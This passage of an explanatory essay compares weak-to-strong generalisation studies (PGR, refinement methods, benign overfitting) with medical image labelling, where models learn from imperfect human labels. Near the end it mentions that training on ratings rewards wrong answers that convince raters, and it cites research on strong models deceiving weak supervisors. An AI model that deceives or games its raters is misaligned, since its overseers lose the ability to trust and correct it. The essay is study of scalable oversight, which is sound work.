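| Tissue, different hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 3% |

The ceiling of 97.9% shows that DINO's analysis of the tissue already contained nearly all the information the task required. Training on AlexNet's labels recovered almost none of it, probably because AlexNet's mistakes followed visible differences between the hospitals' slides. Jeon and colleagues also tested photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, and the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of them.

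To improve on this, they trained several supervisors and had the student learn how much weight to give each one's labels, as Guan's network did for each eye doctor. The student first trains only on images that all the supervisors label the same way, then alternates between adjusting its own settings and adjusting the supervisors' weights. With three supervisors, accuracy on the tissue images rose to 73.7%, closing about a fifth of the gap. The student usually gave the most accurate supervisor the most weight, without seeing any correct answers.

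However, the images on which all supervisors agree include those they all get wrong, so shared errors enter the training at the first step. In the main experiments, the supervisors differed only in their random starting points, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures the variety among human labelers.

PGR can also be misleading when the supervisor scores close to the ceiling. In the team's test on American medical exam questions, one supervisor scored 25.7% and the ceiling was 27.6%. A method that scored one point below the supervisor therefore had a PGR of −53%.

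### Learning a hard sign from images that also show an easy one

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a student can learn a sign its supervisor can't detect. In the paper's mathematical model, an image can show an easy sign, a hard sign or both. The supervisor is a simple network that can only use the easy sign, so it guesses when an image shows only the hard one. But it correctly labels the images that show both, and those labels teach the student what the hard sign means. The student can then recognise the hard sign when it appears alone.

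Whether this works depends on the amount of data and the length of training. In a simulation, the supervisor was 85% accurate, and its student trained on one of three amounts of data:

- With 75 examples, the student memorised all the labels and did about as well as its supervisor.
- With 2,000 examples, it also memorised all the labels, wrong ones included, but still beat its supervisor. Oh and colleagues call this benign overfitting.
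- With 20,000 examples, it became almost perfect early in training and then got worse as training continued.

The proposed explanation for the decline is that a network stops learning from images it already classifies confidently. The wrongly labelled images then have the most influence, and the student begins to unlearn the hard sign. The proof covers only the early success, and the evidence for the later decline comes from experiments.

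The team also tested the idea on pairs of handwritten digits, some of them dimmed to 2% of their brightness. The student was 1.4 points worse than its supervisor with 500 examples, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better with 2,500. This fits the theory, but accuracy varied by up to four points between runs, so the pattern could be due to chance.

The same mechanism could help with a sign like S, which labelers miss 70% of the time when it appears alone. Suppose 500 images show S alone, another 1,000 show it beside an obvious tumour, and labelers mark all of the second group "diseased". The label is then correct for 1,150 of the 1,500 images with S, or 77%. A network that treats S as the same sign in both groups learns that it means disease. With longer training, the network may learn to treat S alone separately and reproduce the labelers' mistake. S is also harder than the hard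 sign in the proof, because labelers are usually wrong about S alone, while a supervisor that guesses is right half the time.

A developer would therefore need to know when to stop training. Ma's team found that when the errors in bowel tissue labels were random, a set of equally noisy labels identified a nearly ideal stopping point. This worked less well for Burns and colleagues, whose supervisors made systematic errors. On the language questions, using the correct answers to choose the stopping point gave a PGR 10 percentage points higher than using the weak labels.

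### Errors that more labels can't remove

Burns and colleagues also compared equally accurate supervisors whose errors had different patterns. When the errors were random flips, the student was far more accurate than its labels. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly and hardly improved on them. In an extreme version, they wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

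Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, studied whether a better method could avoid this. They assume that the strong model already contains several concepts, such as different styles of answering, and that the weak labels are needed only to identify the right one. They compare three methods:

- **Weak training:** the student trains on the supervisor's labels and picks up the supervisor's flaws.
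- **Refinement:** the strong model sees some of the weak labels as examples, writes new labels itself, and trains on those. Some of the unwanted concepts still get into the new labels.
- **Concept identification:** the developer uses the weak labels only to work out which concept is wanted, and takes the content of that concept from the strong model.

Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the first two methods keep some error no matter how many weak labels the developer collects. The third reaches the right answer, but they describe it as idealised and possibly impractical. It also requires the weak labels to resemble the intended concept more than any other concept.

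The "emphysema" labels in ChestX-ray14 don't meet that requirement, because most of the ones Oakden-Rayner checked marked air under the skin. A method that looked for the concept closest to the labels would choose air under the skin instead of the lung disease, and more labels of the same kind would make that choice more certain.

### Where medical labelling resembles supervising a more capable AI

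Medical labels contain real human errors, whereas the errors in the language-model experiments came from a small model. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the small model's mistakes, but they warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. Future models will probably be good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human errors more easily. Medical evidence supports this concern. Networks can learn to predict how individual eye doctors will grade a photograph, and Lim's team found that networks learned crowd workers' mistakes more readily than artificial ones.

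Networks can also pick up the habits of a single expert. In *Adding Seemingly Uninformative Labels Helps in Low Data Regimes* (2020), one radiologist marked the cancers in the training mammograms, which biased the models towards that radiologist's outlines. The bias was only partial, since all the models scored higher against a third radiologist's outlines. Adding labels for other classes, drawn by people without medical training, made the models less sensitive to the choice of expert.

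Weak labels are much cheaper than correct ones, both in medical imaging and in supervising stronger models, and some medical results show that they can be useful. *Employing Weak Annotations for Medical Image Analysis Problems* (2017) reports that a method trained on weak labels produced liver outlines comparable to those of a method trained on full expert labels. *Open-Ended CT Volume Segmentation with Weak Supervision from Language* (2026) extracts from radiology reports only which slices of a CT scan show a finding. Training on these labels along with a few full outlines improved a model's outlines, although the reports did not describe where the edges were. The benefit appeared when full outlines were scarce.

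The third similarity is that a student may detect things its teachers cannot. Networks have found macular edema in photographs, pancreatic cancer on plain CT scans and, in the knee study, sources of pain that the radiologists' grade does not capture. But those networks learned from better sources than doctors' readings of the same images, so they are closer to ceilings than to students of weak supervisors. They show that the images contained information doctors could not see, but not that a network trained on the doctors' labels would have found it.

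### Where the comparison breaks down

Most medical models choose from a few fixed answers. Ten eye doctors grading similar photographs all answer the same question, so their errors can cancel. When people rate long answers or computer programs, two raters may object to different things, and it is harder to say which cases are alike. The low PGR for predicting people's preferences between chatbot answers suggests that such ratings are harder to learn from, though Burns and colleagues don't know why the results were so much worse on that task.

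Doctors can also check a diagnosis later, through a biopsy or years of follow-up. People can check some AI work in a similar way, for example by running a program to see whether it does its job. A hidden security flaw may not show up in such a test, just as a slow-growing tumour may not cause symptoms during follow-up. Burns and colleagues point out that there will be no correct labels for tasks that people can't evaluate at all, and without them nobody can calculate a ceiling or a PGR.

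A medical model also has no stake in its labels and cannot influence them, because people supply them before training begins. Chatbot developers instead have people compare the model's own answers, then train it to give the kind of answer that people prefer. This rewards even wrong answers if they convince raters. Training on ratings can lead a model to blind spots that nobody has noticed, whereas a retinal network copies only those already in its labels. Burns and colleagues leave open whether students trained on weak labels would hold up under this kind of pressure. Somerstep and colleagues cite research by Yang and colleagues on strong models that deceive weak ones.

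All three differences make medical labelling the easier case, so human supervision could work there and still fail with more capable AI. A failure in medicine is therefore stronger evidence about supervising more capable AI than a success is.

### Success on average and failure on one sign

The Thai retinopathy study is the strongest medical evidence that imperfect supervision can be enough. Its model learned mostly from routine screening grades but found far more referable disease than the regional graders did. Such a model is useful to a health service short of eye doctors, even if it has faults.

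Retina specialists found much of the disease that the model missed only by re-reading a random sample of the photographs on which the model and the graders agreed. *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports* (2020) describes a similar problem with agreement among people. A radiology trainee's labels for brain scan reports missed too much to be usable for training, and the researchers concluded that substantial agreement between labellers doesn't guarantee accurate labels.

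A high PGR can hide a failure of this kind. In the constructed example with sign S, the scores are:

| Images | Labelers (supervisor) | Model (student) | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing sign S | 30% | 0% | 100% | −43% |
| All | 77.5% | 95% | 100% | 78% |

The overall PGR is about as high as the best median Burns and colleagues reported for the language questions, but the model misses every patient with S.
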